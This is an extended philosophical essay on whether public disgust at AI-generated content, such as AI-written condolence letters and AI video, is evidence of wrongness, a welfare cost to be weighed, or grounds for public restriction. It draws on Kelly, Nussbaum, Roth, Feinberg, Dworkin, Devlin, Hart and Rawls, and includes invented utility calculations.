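Another argument starts from what disgust is for. Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, holds that disgust combines two older systems, one that evolved to protect the gut from poisons and one that protected the whole body from parasites and infection. Both err on the side of caution. Suppose, for illustration, that eating bad food harms a forager a hundred times as much as missing a meal. The forager does best to refuse any food with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. Refusing food with a 2% chance is therefore sensible, even though 98 out of 100 such refusals waste a good meal.

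People also learn from those around them what to find disgusting. In Kelly's account, this allowed disgust to evolve to support social rules and the boundaries between groups, but it still produces many false alarms and worries about contamination. It is prudent to avoid everything a sick man has touched during an epidemic, but avoiding everyone who has eaten with an outsider protects nobody. False alarms about social rules can also harm other people. Someone who wrongly condemns a marriage harms the couple, whereas a forager who wrongly rejects a berry goes hungry himself.

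Kelly concludes that disgust is not even a vaguely reliable sign of moral wrongness and that we should discount the intuitions it produces, though he does not say that disgusted people are always mistaken. He imagines someone who feels disgust at all wrong acts and at nothing else, and says that her judgements would still be justified by whatever standard shows that her disgust is accurate. That seems only half right. A thermometer doesn't make the room warm, but once we have checked it we can use it to learn the temperature. In the same way, this woman's disgust at a new practice would be excellent evidence that the practice was wrong. So Kelly's case depends on his claim that real people's disgust is unreliable. The history of false alarms about food makes that claim plausible but doesn't show how unreliable disgust is.

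The Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä applies the argument to biotechnology, as Cook summarises in *Yelping at the yuck factor*. Niemelä thinks people understand life through a "folk biology", a set of instinctive expectations about how living things behave and reproduce. Cloning seems strange because it is mechanical and asexual, which violates those expectations, and its strangeness makes it easy for campaigners to stir up fear and disgust. But a practice can be hard to grasp intuitively without being bad or dangerous.

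A similar explanation could apply to AI-written letters, because people expect a letter to be written by a person. But Niemelä's theory explains puzzlement better than revulsion. Quantum physics violates our expectations about objects more thoroughly than any chatbot does, and hardly anybody finds it repulsive. Some of the people who most dislike AI prose understand very well how models produce it.

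### What three past cases show

Interracial marriage is the critics' clearest example. Clark and Fessler (2015) point out in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* that laws against it were once the norm in the United States, and that their defenders used the language of purity. Today the vast majority of Americans who call themselves conservative approve of such marriages. White Southerners had lived alongside black people for generations, so the old disgust was more than unease at something new. This counts against the idea that long acquaintance makes disgust more trustworthy, which was the best reason for listening to mourners about letters. However, those Southerners had grown up with laws and customs that kept black people in a lower position, and their disgust, unlike a preference for letters from friends, helped to maintain them.

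Kahan (1998) compares two American murder cases that show what can happen when officials share a defendant's disgust at homosexuality. Stephen Carr shot two women whom he had watched making love at a remote campsite, killing one of them, and said the sight had revolted him. The court refused to treat his revulsion as a mitigating factor. Richard Bernardski killed two gay men, and his judge, who openly shared his dislike of "queers", gave him a sentence like those for manslaughter, in effect treating the victims' lives as worth less.

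Even so, the Bernardski case can't persuade everybody that disgust at homosexuality was a mistake, because a person could deplore the sentence and still think gay relationships are wrong. Nussbaum suspects that Kass has homosexuality in mind when he says that people have not always been right to lose their old repugnances. To convince someone like that, she has to argue that gay relationships harm nobody, and she does. That argument then settles the matter, and the history of disgust adds little.

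In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a closer parallel to AI because people recoiled from a technique rather than a group of people. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, millions have followed, and most people no longer find the idea shocking. The early disgust was therefore a poor guide to how the children would fare. But some people still oppose IVF because clinics discard embryos, and the children's health has no bearing on that objection. Doctors can at least check whether a child is healthy, whereas it is much harder to say what would show that a bereaved family lost nothing by receiving a condolence letter written by AI.

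### Does the argument prove too much?

Every moral emotion has an evolutionary history, including sympathy and a parent's love, so an argument that discredited disgust merely for having one would discredit them all. Kelly agrees, which is why he calls his argument selective. He thinks the particular history of disgust makes it unfit for moral use. He compares this to how we treat intuitions about physics. Bombardiers have to learn to ignore the intuition that an object dropped from a plane will fall straight down, but nobody concludes from this that all intuitions are worthless.

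He admits, however, that he has no general account of what makes a psychological mechanism "problematic", so critics could discount other emotions in the same way. Clark and Fessler quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, himself a critic of disgust, who calls empathy "parochial, narrow-minded, and innumerate". Empathy makes people more willing to help one identifiable victim than a large number they can't see. Yet few people conclude that feeling sorry for someone is no evidence that they need help. We correct for the bias and still treat the emotion as evidence, and a defender of disgust could argue that we should do the same with disgust.

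It would be better to judge disgust by how reliable it has been than by how it evolved. Freiman and Lerner, in *Self Ownership and Disgust*, reject some of the evolutionary arguments but still consider disgust unreliable. They say that it regularly leads to moral judgements that no plausible theory would accept, and that it can be manipulated in ways we wouldn't expect of a reliable guide. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, argues that inducing disgust hardly changes people's moral judgements, so the evidence on manipulation is open to dispute. Nussbaum's contrast between disgust and anger also provides the standard that Kelly lacks, which is whether an emotion comes with a claim that other people can check. Sympathy meets this standard because we can find out whether someone is suffering.

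### Kahan's defence of disgust

In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Besong distinguishes and rejects two claims in Kelly's work: that disgust should have no weight in moral judgement, and that nobody should use it to motivate people. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues most persuasively against the second.

Kahan points out that criminal law already relies on disgust. Many American states allow the death penalty for murders that are "outrageously or wantonly vile", so jurors in effect have to consult their own revulsion. He thinks legal theorists ignore this because disgust is judgemental and they prefer to sound tolerant. In a passage that Clark and Fessler quote, he says that liberals should change what disgusts people instead of trying to eliminate disgust. He sees hate-crime laws as an attempt to do this, because they make bigots the object of revulsion. He argues that if egalitarians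 gave up disgust, their opponents would keep using it and face less resistance.

Disgust has served many different causes. Clark and Fessler mention moral vegetarianism, campaigns against smoking, and condemnation of racism, hypocrisy and betrayal. They also doubt that disgust is uniquely dehumanising, citing work by Roger Giner-Sorolla and Pascale Russell in which anger and fear also contributed to seeing other groups as animal-like. If that is right, anger is less safe than Nussbaum suggests.

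Nussbaum replies that disgust at an act spreads to the person who did it. People who are angry with a racist may want him to apologise and change, but people who find him disgusting want him out of their sight. She fears that disgust at terrorists could easily spread to Muslims in general. *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014), which Kelly wrote with Nicolae Morar, similarly says that disgust is hard to direct and that "a tool that cannot be controlled is a bad tool".

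Kahan is probably right that disgust can't be kept out of the law entirely, and a court that pretends otherwise may be swayed by disgust without examining it. But the court in Carr's case didn't need a theory of disgust. It said that a reasonable person would have stopped watching and left. And if campaigners can attach disgust to either side of a dispute, their success in doing so is no evidence about which side is right. Calling AI content "slop" to protect illustrators' jobs may be an effective tactic in a good cause, but the case for protecting those jobs has to rest on something other than disgust.

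### The people behind the output

Nussbaum's history is of disgust at groups of people, such as Jews, women and gay men, but someone who finds an AI-generated picture revolting need not be degrading anybody. Her theory that disgust is a response to reminders of our animal nature doesn't fit well either. Distorted bodies in AI images might remind a viewer of decay, but a bland chatbot paragraph does not. That history is therefore a weak reason to discount disgust at AI content itself.

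But AI content usually reaches readers through a person. Suppose a widower with dyslexia uses a chatbot to answer condolence letters. A reader who finds AI prose disgusting may come to feel the same about him. Rozin found that people refuse well-washed clothes that someone with an infectious disease has worn, and a reader might likewise reject the widower's letter because a chatbot corrected the spelling, even if every thought in it was his own. He did choose to use the chatbot, and choices are open to criticism in a way that ancestry is not. But giving up the chatbot would be much harder for him than for a fluent writer, so general contempt for AI-assisted writing would burden him more.

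People falsely accused of using AI haven't even made that choice. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2025) mentions accusations that treat frequent em dashes as a reliable sign of AI writing. Suppose 20 of 100 students submit essays written by a chatbot. Their tutor correctly suspects 16 of them, but also suspects 8 of the 80 who wrote their own. A third of the suspected students are then innocent, even though the tutor was right about 90% of the honest ones. If the tutor is angry about cheating, an innocent student can answer with notes and earlier drafts. Disgust may be harder to dispel, and some suspicion may linger even after the student has proved their innocence, though this is a guess based on the experiment on clothes.

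People can also feel contempt for those who enjoy AI content. Nussbaum describes Robert Kaster's study of the Roman word *fastidium*, which covered both disgust and an aristocrat's disdain for inferiors. Because the two feelings blended, Romans readily thought of low-ranking people as disgusting. Lex Academic's suggestion that cultivated people feel the ick more strongly invites the same confusion. Someone who believes it can take their dislike of AI pictures as a sign of refinement and think less of an aunt who shares them.

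### Whether slop has uses

Kommers and colleagues think critics dismiss slop too quickly. They define typical slop by three features: it looks competent but lacks substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can mass-produce it. They ask why it spreads if it is worthless, and answer that people want more content than humans can supply, especially content that suits very particular tastes. A picture of someone walking on the moon may interest only that person, which could never justify paying an artist, but AI can make one almost for free.

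Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop may have artistic value. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, the commercial culture of the "urban masses", as a parasite on real art. His targets included Tin Pan Alley songs, which Americans now honour as part of the Great American Songbook, and Norman Rockwell, who now has his own museum. They expect people to find meaning in slop too, because people express themselves with whatever is available.

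The argument that slop is useful succeeds against the claim that slop must be worthless because it disgusts critics, but it doesn't show that slop's uses are good. One of the argument's own examples of what people can try to do with slop is a dictator producing enough propaganda to stay popular, which is a social function but a bad one.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, agree that slop deserves study but reject most of this defence. They focus on an example in which a child enjoys an AI video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear. They argue that the video lacks the emptiness and mass audience of slop as Kommers and colleagues define it, because the child is making a joke and the video is for private viewing. They also argue that one child's amusement doesn't show that slop is good for society, and that technology companies design their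 platforms to create demand for endless content.

They are also unconvinced by the comparison with kitsch. Critics have been wrong about some low culture but right about spam. Kitsch gave people shared objects to discuss and borrowed from artistic standards that its audience recognised, whereas a video made for one viewer does neither. They contrast such videos with fan fiction, whose writers share conventions and give each other feedback.

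The reply is right about the dancing father, but its argument against artistic value relies on the same questionable definition. Nishal and colleagues say that slop lacks communicative intent by definition, and so can't earn a place in culture as kitsch did. But many people would call the father's video slop even though it contains a joke. If they are right, some slop does communicate something, and the definition can't rule out its having value. If they are wrong, much of what disgusts people as slop isn't slop. Either way, one has to look at the particular video to judge whether it has value.

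Nishal and colleagues end with harms that Kommers and colleagues leave out, such as the energy used to generate videos, the power that technology companies gain, and the flooding of political debate. Other people can check and dispute all of these, as Nussbaum requires. They can also check whether the father agreed to appear in the video. He never did, which would give him a fair complaint even if everyone else found it charming.

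## The view that aversion is a cost to be weighed

If Nussbaum is right, a widow's disgust at an AI-written condolence letter is no evidence that sending it was wrong. On a third view, the funeral director who sent it should still weigh her distress against the good the letters do.

This view usually rests on welfarism. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes welfarism as making moral judgements depend only on the utility of individuals, roughly how well their lives go. Utilitarianism is the version that adds everyone's utility together. Welfarists don't ask whether a feeling is wise before they count it. A hotel guest who is terrified of a spider will sleep badly, so the owner has a reason to move her to another room even though he knows the spider is harmless.

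"Utility" can mean how people feel or whether they get what they want. Economists usually use the second definition. Keeping the use of AI secret prevents the harm only under the first. If a widow wants letters only from people who knew her husband, a letter written by AI frustrates that preference even if she never finds out.

People's preferences can also rest on mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi, whose work Chang discusses, distinguished a person's manifest preferences from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He wanted society to count the true ones. If the widow recoils because she wrongly believes the funeral home gave her husband's medical records to a chatbot company, the director should tell her the truth before he gives up on the letters. If she still recoils once she knows, he has to count her reaction in full.

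### Repugnance as a constraint on markets

The economist Alvin Roth designs markets and other systems for matching people with jobs, schools and organs. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he says that other people's distaste has often limited what he and his colleagues could do, and that it is as real a constraint as technology.

His first example is horsemeat, which Californians voted in 1998, by about 60% to 40%, to stop restaurants from serving. The law exists because many Californians found it repugnant for anyone, even strangers, to eat a horse. It doesn't protect diners from bad meat or horses from slaughter, since Californians may still kill horses for other purposes and apparently may still sell the meat as pet food.

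Such rules can hurt the people they bind. Some French towns banned dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person. A dwarf who made his living this way took his case to the United Nations and lost. He had argued that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. Roth reads the decision as treating dwarf tossing as a harm to everyone, because it diminished human dignity. A welfarist would also have to weigh the man's lost wages and his own view of his dignity.

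Economists often respond to repugnance by explaining the gains from trade more clearly, but Roth thinks this seldom persuades anybody. Paying for kidneys is illegal in the United States, although many patients need a kidney and a healthy person can live with only one. Roth and his colleagues therefore helped design exchanges without payment. If two patients each have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't match, each patient can receive a kidney from the other's donor. Transplant doctors accepted this, and patients got some of the benefit of a market without the payment that people found repugnant.

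A funeral director could do something similar. If families mind AI writing the letters but not keeping the records, it could remind him of the anniversary of a death and he could write the letter himself.

However, a constraint is different from a moral cost. A company that drops an AI product because it fears a boycott is protecting its own income. People with no money to withhold and no influence over the law don't constrain the company, but a welfarist counts their distress as much as anyone else's. A powerful group can also impose a constraint that nobody ought to respect. For example, gay marriage is on Roth's list of transactions that people have found repugnant.

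Roth also shows that repugnance changes. Lending at interest once repelled people across Europe, and many people in the early 1800s saw life insurance as a bet on a death. A feeling that fades is hard to interpret for someone who, like Kass, treats repugnance as evidence. A welfarist can welcome the change because fewer people are suffering. Fading also affects how the harm of an aversion compares with the benefits of the practice that causes it. Suppose an aversion does 100 units of harm in its first year and half as much each year after that, while the practice brings a steady benefit of 30 units a year. The practice looks bad at first, but its total benefit overtakes the total harm in the seventh year.

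Repugnance is hard to predict, though. Dwarf tossing repels people in many countries, while wife carrying, a race in which men carry women over an obstacle course, has a world championship. Predicting which uses of AI will repel people may be just as hard. In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Roth cites a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of how morally repugnant Americans found automating each of 940 occupations. On a scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and file clerks 2.17, which is no surprise. But athletes scored 5.52, only slightly less than administrative law judges at 5.62.

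### Feinberg's tests for offence

Roth explains what repugnance does to markets, but not how much of it is enough to justify restricting other people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to answer that question for the criminal law. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), he defends the offence principle, which says that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

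He uses "offence" broadly. A passage on MIT OpenCourseWare includes irritation, anxiety, embarrassment and even boredom among the states he has in mind. Notes for a Pomona College course raise the worry that everyone finds something offensive. If any offence were enough to justify a ban, the law could forbid almost anything.

Feinberg proposes measuring how serious the offence is and weighing it against the value of the conduct. He asks readers to imagine riding a crowded bus while other passengers do a series of revolting things. You could get off, but you would have to pay again and would probably be late. These passengers have taken away some of your freedom, much as a neighbour's noise would. The table applies his tests to AI video in a general feed that also carries posts from friends and in an app that shows only AI video.

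| Feinberg's test | AI video in a general feed | AI video in an app people choose to open |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity: how strong is the offence? | Mild for most clips, severe for a few | Much the same for anyone offended |
| Duration: how long does it last? | Seconds per clip, but many times a day | Until the person closes the app |
| Extent: how many people would it offend? | Possibly a large share of users | Probably few of those who open it |
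| Ease of avoidance | Poor, because people must see a clip to recognise it | Good, because they can stay away |
| Consent | They agreed to a feed, though not to this | They chose it |
| Unusual sensitivity | Discount offence that hardly anyone else would feel | The same |
| Value of the conduct | Amusement, expression and income, most of which could survive a move | The same, with fewer places left to move to |

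Feinberg's tests count much more heavily against AI video in a general feed than in an app made for it, even if the clips are identical. Leaving the feed means losing touch with friends, so its users are in a similar position to the passengers on Feinberg's bus. People who open the AI app have chosen to watch AI video, so their complaints carry less weight, like a filmgoer's complaint that a horror film was frightening. The tests therefore give a platform a good reason to keep AI video away from people who dislike it, but little reason to close the app. A platform also needs less justification than a legislature does, since it is only moving a video and not punishing anyone.

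A strict welfarist would reject two of Feinberg's tests, which discount the offence of people who agreed to the risk and of people who are unusually sensitive. A utilitarian would count at full strength both the fear of a horror-film customer and the distress of someone who panics at every computer-generated face, because both are real. Feinberg has the better rule for restrictions, because otherwise the most easily upset person on a platform would have the most control over it. The utilitarian is right that the panic still matters, and a platform could help the person who panics without removing the faces for everybody else.

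Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts that offence can limit a person's freedom but argues that regulating it may encourage people to become more easily offended. Nobody regulates the sound of chewing, and most people learn to ignore it. If a platform removed AI clips whenever users complained, it might teach them to look for AI clips and to mind them more, in which case the policy would cause some of the aversion it was meant to reduce.

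The tests work least well for people who never see the clips and are upset only to know that others watch them. They can't avoid this knowledge by closing an app. In the passage from MIT's course, Feinberg considers people who want to punish such unwitnessed and harmless conduct. If they rely on the offence principle, they must show that their distress outweighs other people's interest in doing as they like in private, and it seldom will. If they think the conduct should be illegal because it is immoral, even if it upset nobody, they are relying on legal moralism, which Feinberg rejects. Feinberg also says, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, that laws governing private affairs are expensive to enforce and always have harmful side effects. The laws against homosexuality, for instance, led to blackmail and arbitrary prosecutions.

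### Should every preference count?

Many philosophers think that some preferences should have no weight. Chang repeats an example from Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority strongly dislikes even knowing that a small minority lives nearby. If every preference counts, expelling the minority might increase total utility. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real people never hate intensely enough for their satisfaction to outweigh the victims' suffering. But Chang points out that the hatred needn't be intense if there are enough haters. If expulsion lowers each victim's utility by 10,000 units and raises each bigot's by 1, it increases total utility once there are more than 10,000 bigots per victim.

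Amartya Sen compared two cases. In one, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each man's utility is the same in both cases. A welfarist therefore has to say that the two outcomes are equally good, which hardly anyone believes.

One response is to give the victims rights that no sum of preferences can override. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) calls this retreat to rights premature. If some preferences are "dirty", he thinks we should first see whether we can launder them. He suggests input filters, which exclude certain kinds of preference before we add up the rest. We would still have to decide which kinds to exclude.

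Harsanyi would leave out antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. This rule excludes the preferences of the bigots and the torturer. It wouldn't exclude much aversion to AI, because most people who wish their neighbours would stop watching AI videos bear them no ill will, and may even think the neighbours would be happier reading a book.

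The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude more preferences. In 1977 he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, and Harsanyi later accepted this.

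Dworkin's best-known reason for excluding external preferences was that counting them is a form of double counting. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* gives the example that my wish to be rich and your wish to be rich should both count, but my wish that you be poor should not. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference is counted twice here. I hold both wishes, and ignoring one looks more like undercounting me.

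*Is There a Right to Pornography?*, a 1981 essay by Ronald Dworkin, describes a community in which many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Suppose she and a less popular man want the last hospital bed equally badly. If her admirers' wishes are counted, she gets it because people like her more. Under the constitution, everyone is supposed to count equally, but in practice Sarah counts for more. In the same way, if the majority's contempt for a pastime counts against it, people who enjoy it lose because others look down on them.

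Dworkin also argues that counting such preferences is contradictory. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so, he says, they must consider the Nazi's theory false and work to defeat it. They can't also have a duty to help the Nazi get what that theory demands. Chang doubts that this is a strict contradiction, because a utilitarian could argue against a view and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. But Chang thinks such a utilitarian is in an awkward position, because part of his job becomes surveying opinion and he has to sacrifice some people's interests to opinions he considers false.

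Chang's more modest criticism seems right, and Sarah's case is more convincing than the charge of contradiction. Her case also shows what is wrong with letting simple disapproval decide what others may watch. If 10,000 people dislike the thought of an old man watching AI cat videos in his own kitchen, his taste is unpopular, but it is hard to see why he should have to give up the videos for that reason.

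But Dworkin's rule also excludes kind preferences. Someone who avoids AI images because she wants illustrators to keep their jobs has an external preference, because it is about what other people get. The illustrators' own interest in their jobs still counts in full. Leaving out her concern only stops illustrators with many sympathetic fans from counting for more than those with few.

Chang thinks Dworkin is wrong to also exclude personal choices that come from moral beliefs. An environmentalist may find recycling satisfying because she thinks it is right. If her satisfaction didn't count, planners would have a reason to make her recycle less, as if her conscience were a mistake. Chang would count moral beliefs about a person's own life and ignore only those about how others should live. If a teacher refuses on principle to use AI for her own lessons, that preference would therefore count,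 but her wish that the teacher next door stop using it would not.

### "I dislike seeing it" and "I dislike that others watch it"

External preferences are easy to define but much harder to identify in a real complaint. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy mentions that critics doubt whether there is a clear line between them and personal preferences. Someone who writes "get this AI rubbish off my feed" may be tired of seeing it, appalled that other people like it, or both.

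Dworkin discusses the same problem with pornographic billboards. A government committee led by Bernard Williams had recommended restricting public displays of pornography while allowing its private use. Under this policy, the disgust of people who saw the displays would count, but not that of people who merely knew that others were looking at pornography. Dworkin asks why, since millions might be upset to know about a billboard that few people ever pass, and their total distress could easily be greater.

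People's reasons for disliking the billboards are mixed too. Some dislike being reminded of what their neighbours enjoy. Others hate their own interest in the pictures, or want their children to grow up with different attitudes to sex. Dworkin thinks better surveys couldn't fully separate these motives, because our words for motives aren't precise enough. He is probably right, but some simple questions would help. A platform could ask users whether they would still object if AI clips appeared only in an app they never opened. Those who say no have a mostly personal complaint.

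What other people watch can also affect a person's own life. If a platform recommends whatever is popular and a million strangers enjoy AI clips, someone who hates those clips will see more of them. If children at school talk only about AI clips, a parent will find it harder to interest her own child in anything else. Part of what these people mind is the effect on themselves, even if they seem to be complaining about others' choices, and Dworkin's rule shouldn't exclude that part.

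As a practical solution, Dworkin would allow a restriction based on mixed motives if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even in their own eyes. He thinks zoning for pornography shops could pass this test if customers had to travel no further than people do for stereos or second-hand books. He accepts that customers might feel embarrassed as a by-product of the rule, but he thinks the state must not embarrass them on purpose.

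By this standard, a platform could move AI video to a separate tab, which would add one tap for its fans, but could not put a badge on their profiles to shame them. The people who make the videos are a harder case, since some may earn their living from the general feed and would lose much of their audience. Some videos also depend on where people see them. Dworkin mentions the urinal that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art, which would have had no artistic point in a public toilet. Similarly, an artist can't make viewers wonder whether a clip is real if it appears in a tab marked "AI".

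### An invented example with 1,000 users

Suppose that a video platform with 1,000 users is deciding whether to allow AI video (the numbers are invented). Compared with a ban, which scores zero, allowing it would give 300 users a gain of 4 units each, or 1,200 in total. Another 500 would see it and dislike it, losing 2 units each, or 1,000 in total. The remaining 200 would never see it but would dislike that others watch it, and they would also lose 2 units each, or 400 in total.

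| | Counting every preference | Leaving out external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 300 users who enjoy it | +1,200 | +1,200 |
| 500 users who see it and dislike it | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 200 users who dislike others watching it | −400 | 0 |
| **Total without a filter** | **−200** | **+200** |
| **Total with a filter** | **+600** | **+1,000** |

Without a filter, a platform that counts every preference should ban AI video, but one that follows Dworkin should allow it.

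If the platform can build a filter that costs 100 and removes 90% of the loss to people who see the videos, those 500 users lose 100 instead of 1,000. After subtracting the cost of the filter, the totals rise by 800. Allowing AI video with the filter then beats both a ban and an unfiltered feed under either way of counting, so the platform no longer has to decide whether Dworkin was right.

Both ways of counting favour AI video over a ban only if the filter removes more than 30% of the exposure cost. If it removed only 20%, the totals would be −100 and +300, and the disagreement would return. The filter also does nothing for the 200 users who object to other people's viewing. If they minded by more than 5 units each, counting their preferences would again favour a ban. If Simpson is right about offence, and the arrival of a filter led these users to mind twice as much, the total counting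 everyone would fall from +600 to +200 but stay positive.

Users' mixed motives don't necessarily change what a platform should do. Suppose half of the 500 users' aversion is to other people enjoying the videos, which a filter can't change. The filter then removes 450 units of aversion instead of 900. The overall total is still +150, so the platform should still choose AI video with a filter. The answer would change only if more than two-thirds of their aversion were to other people's enjoyment. In this case, the platform needs only a rough idea of what its users mean by "get this off my feed".

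A real platform couldn't fill in the table so easily. It could count the users who press "hide", but that wouldn't show whether one person's amusement is worth 4 units and another's irritation 2. It would have to guess those values from how much effort people put into finding or avoiding the videos, and people with little time may put in less effort than they would like.

A larger difficulty is that adding up aversion can hide who feels it. Suppose the 300 fans are enjoying a clip of a dead comedian, and the only person who objects is his daughter. Their enjoyment comes to 1,200 units, so the clip would have to hurt her 600 times as much as an ordinary AI clip annoys an ordinary user before the sum favoured removing it. A filter on her own feed would hardly help, because she objects to strangers laughing at an imitation of her father. Dworkin's rule might exclude her objection entirely, since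 a wish about what strangers watch looks external. Yet she has a much better complaint than the 200 users who dislike other people's taste. The explanation would have to be that she is entitled to some say over how her father's face is used, which doesn't depend on how bad she feels.

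## The view that a public may act on its aversion

A public might claim the same sort of authority over its common life that the comedian's daughter seems to have over the use of her father's face. The people of a town could then keep AI out of certain things simply because they don't want it there. Nussbaum's criticisms of disgust don't refute this view, because it doesn't depend on the aversion being wise. But defenders of the view still have to explain which matters belong to the public.

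### Devlin's case for enforcing shared morals

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, made the best-known argument that a society may enforce its morals by law. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden had recommended decriminalizing sex between consenting men in private, because some private morality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959) replied in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture to the British Academy, that nobody can define in advance an area of private morality that the law may not enter.

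Devlin thinks people cannot form a society without shared ideas about how to behave, as well as a shared government. For example, England adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but it now binds non-Christians too, because it has become part of how their society is organized. Since a society needs a common morality as much as it needs a government, he reasons, it may use the law to protect both. He compares vice with treason, arguing that no theory limits in advance what a state may do about either. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but society would be very different if half the population did it. Devlin doubts that anyone can say how many people must do it before the law may intervene.

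For Devlin, a practice is immoral for the law's purposes if any twelve people drawn at random would probably condemn it unanimously after discussing it. They needn't have reasons, and their judgement "may be largely a matter of feeling". But Devlin uses this test instead of a majority vote, and it is much stricter. Twelve random people have an even chance of all holding a view before discussion only if about 94% of the public holds it. If 62% hold it, as in Gallup's result on AI-generated people in advertisements, only about one group in 300 would start out unanimous. Discussion might persuade the doubters to join the rest, or persuade the rest to be more tolerant.

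Devlin says it would be wrong to ban something simply out of disgust. But he doesn't think lawmakers can ignore disgust that is "deeply felt and not manufactured", because it is a good indication that people are reaching the limit of what they will tolerate. Before acting on it, lawmakers must conclude, after deliberation, that the practice injures society. Yet he also says that if people calmly regard a vice as so abominable that its mere presence offends them, he can't see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. This blurs the requirement, because it is hard to tell whether the injury is anything more than the offence.

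Devlin also wants the law to allow as much freedom as a society can bear, to respect privacy where possible, and to be slow to act, because indignation may fade within a generation while laws are hard to repeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out that many writers get his conclusion wrong, and that he favoured decriminalising gay sex. He defended society's authority to make such laws, though it may often be wiser not to use that authority. He might well have said that a town revolted by AI condolence letters could ban them, but advised it to wait.

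### Hart's reply

H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality*. *Selected Topics in Philosophy*, a university course reader (Burra, 2018), reprints the central passages. Hart separates a society's "positive morality", the rules its members actually accept, from "critical morality", the principles by which we judge any society's rules. A town's positive morality may include a rule against AI letters. Whether the town should punish people for sending them is a question of critical morality, and the town's disapproval doesn't answer it. Punishment needs a justification because it takes away people's liberty or property, and the threat of it can make people miserable even if they never break the law.

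Devlin's justification is that a society disintegrates when it loses its common morality. Hart treats this as a factual claim and finds no evidence for it in the lecture beyond a vague reference to history. He gives it no more credit than the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Devlin could do without evidence only if a society were identical with its present morals, but then any change in them would destroy it, and we could never say that a society's morals had changed. Devlin compares a change in sexual morals to treason, but Hart would compare it to a peaceful amendment of the constitution. Hart adds that a society devoted to persecuting a minority might be better off disintegrating.

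Devlin's other evidence is that a killer can't defend himself by saying that his victim asked to die. He thinks the only explanation is that the law is enforcing a moral principle, the sanctity of life. Hart replies that the law may instead be protecting people from their own bad decisions. Similarly, a state might restrict AI companions because lonely people come to regret relying on them, without taking any view on whether such companions are repugnant.

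Hart is right about disintegration, and nobody expects a town to collapse because of AI letters. But Devlin's point about drunkenness suggests a better argument. If one family in a hundred sends AI letters, a condolence letter still shows that somebody sat down and thought about the dead. If most families send them, even a letter that a friend wrote unaided looks suspect, and the friend can't easily prove otherwise. People who never use AI then lose something because of what others do in private. Hart could accept this harm as a possible reason for a law because it can be investigated. But the town would then have to show that the harm occurs, and this view was supposed to let it act without doing so.

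In the 1960s most criminal law theorists thought that Hart had clearly won his debate with Devlin. But *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* (Lacey 2022) reports that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking the anniversary of Hart's book thought Devlin had the better of the argument. This may be partly because later "legal moralists" have repaired his position. One of them, Michael Moore, thinks that an act's actual wrongness, whatever the public believes about it, is a reason to criminalise it. He opposes laws against gay sex because there is nothing wrong with it. Moore's view is more plausible than Devlin's, but it gives no authority to shared feeling. Someone who wanted to ban AI letters on Moore's grounds would first have to show that the letters are wrong, as Kass tried to do for cloning.

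Devlin doesn't rely entirely on shared feeling either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what he would say if the twelve jurors cared nothing for privacy and wanted to imprison adulterers. He seems to treat privacy and liberty as safeguards that apply even if the jurors don't value them.

### Reasons that other people could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls offers a different test, which he calls "public reason". People who use state power over others must justify it with reasons those others could reasonably accept, and can't simply appeal to their own religion or complete moral outlook. Rawls and Devlin both want laws that reasonable citizens could accept, but Devlin expects any twelve of them to agree, while Rawls thinks reasonable people will always disagree about morality because they weigh evidence and values differently.

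Suppose an AI-written letter comforted a man whose mother had died. He could accept a law against passing off a machine's words as a friend's, because somebody could deceive him that way too. But he could hardly accept a ban on all AI letters if its only basis was that his neighbours find them profane. To him, that would be like having to follow another religion's mourning customs.

A defender of public authority can reply that towns act on shared feeling all the time. On an old street, a council may forbid an owner to replace a slate roof with plastic, even if the plastic keeps out the rain as well and endangers nobody. Zoning rules may keep a burger bar out of a square because residents like the square as it is. Few people think such rules are tyrannical, and many owners put up with them even if they would have voted against them.

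Rawls could allow this, because he applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a rule about roofs is neither. Jonathan Quong, another defender of public reason, thinks this limit lets governments do too much on controversial grounds, such as spending large sums on the arts. But the roof rule also has a justification that the owner could accept without caring about slate. The street can look only one way at a time, so somebody's taste has to prevail, and a fair vote gives everyone an equal say in whose taste that is.

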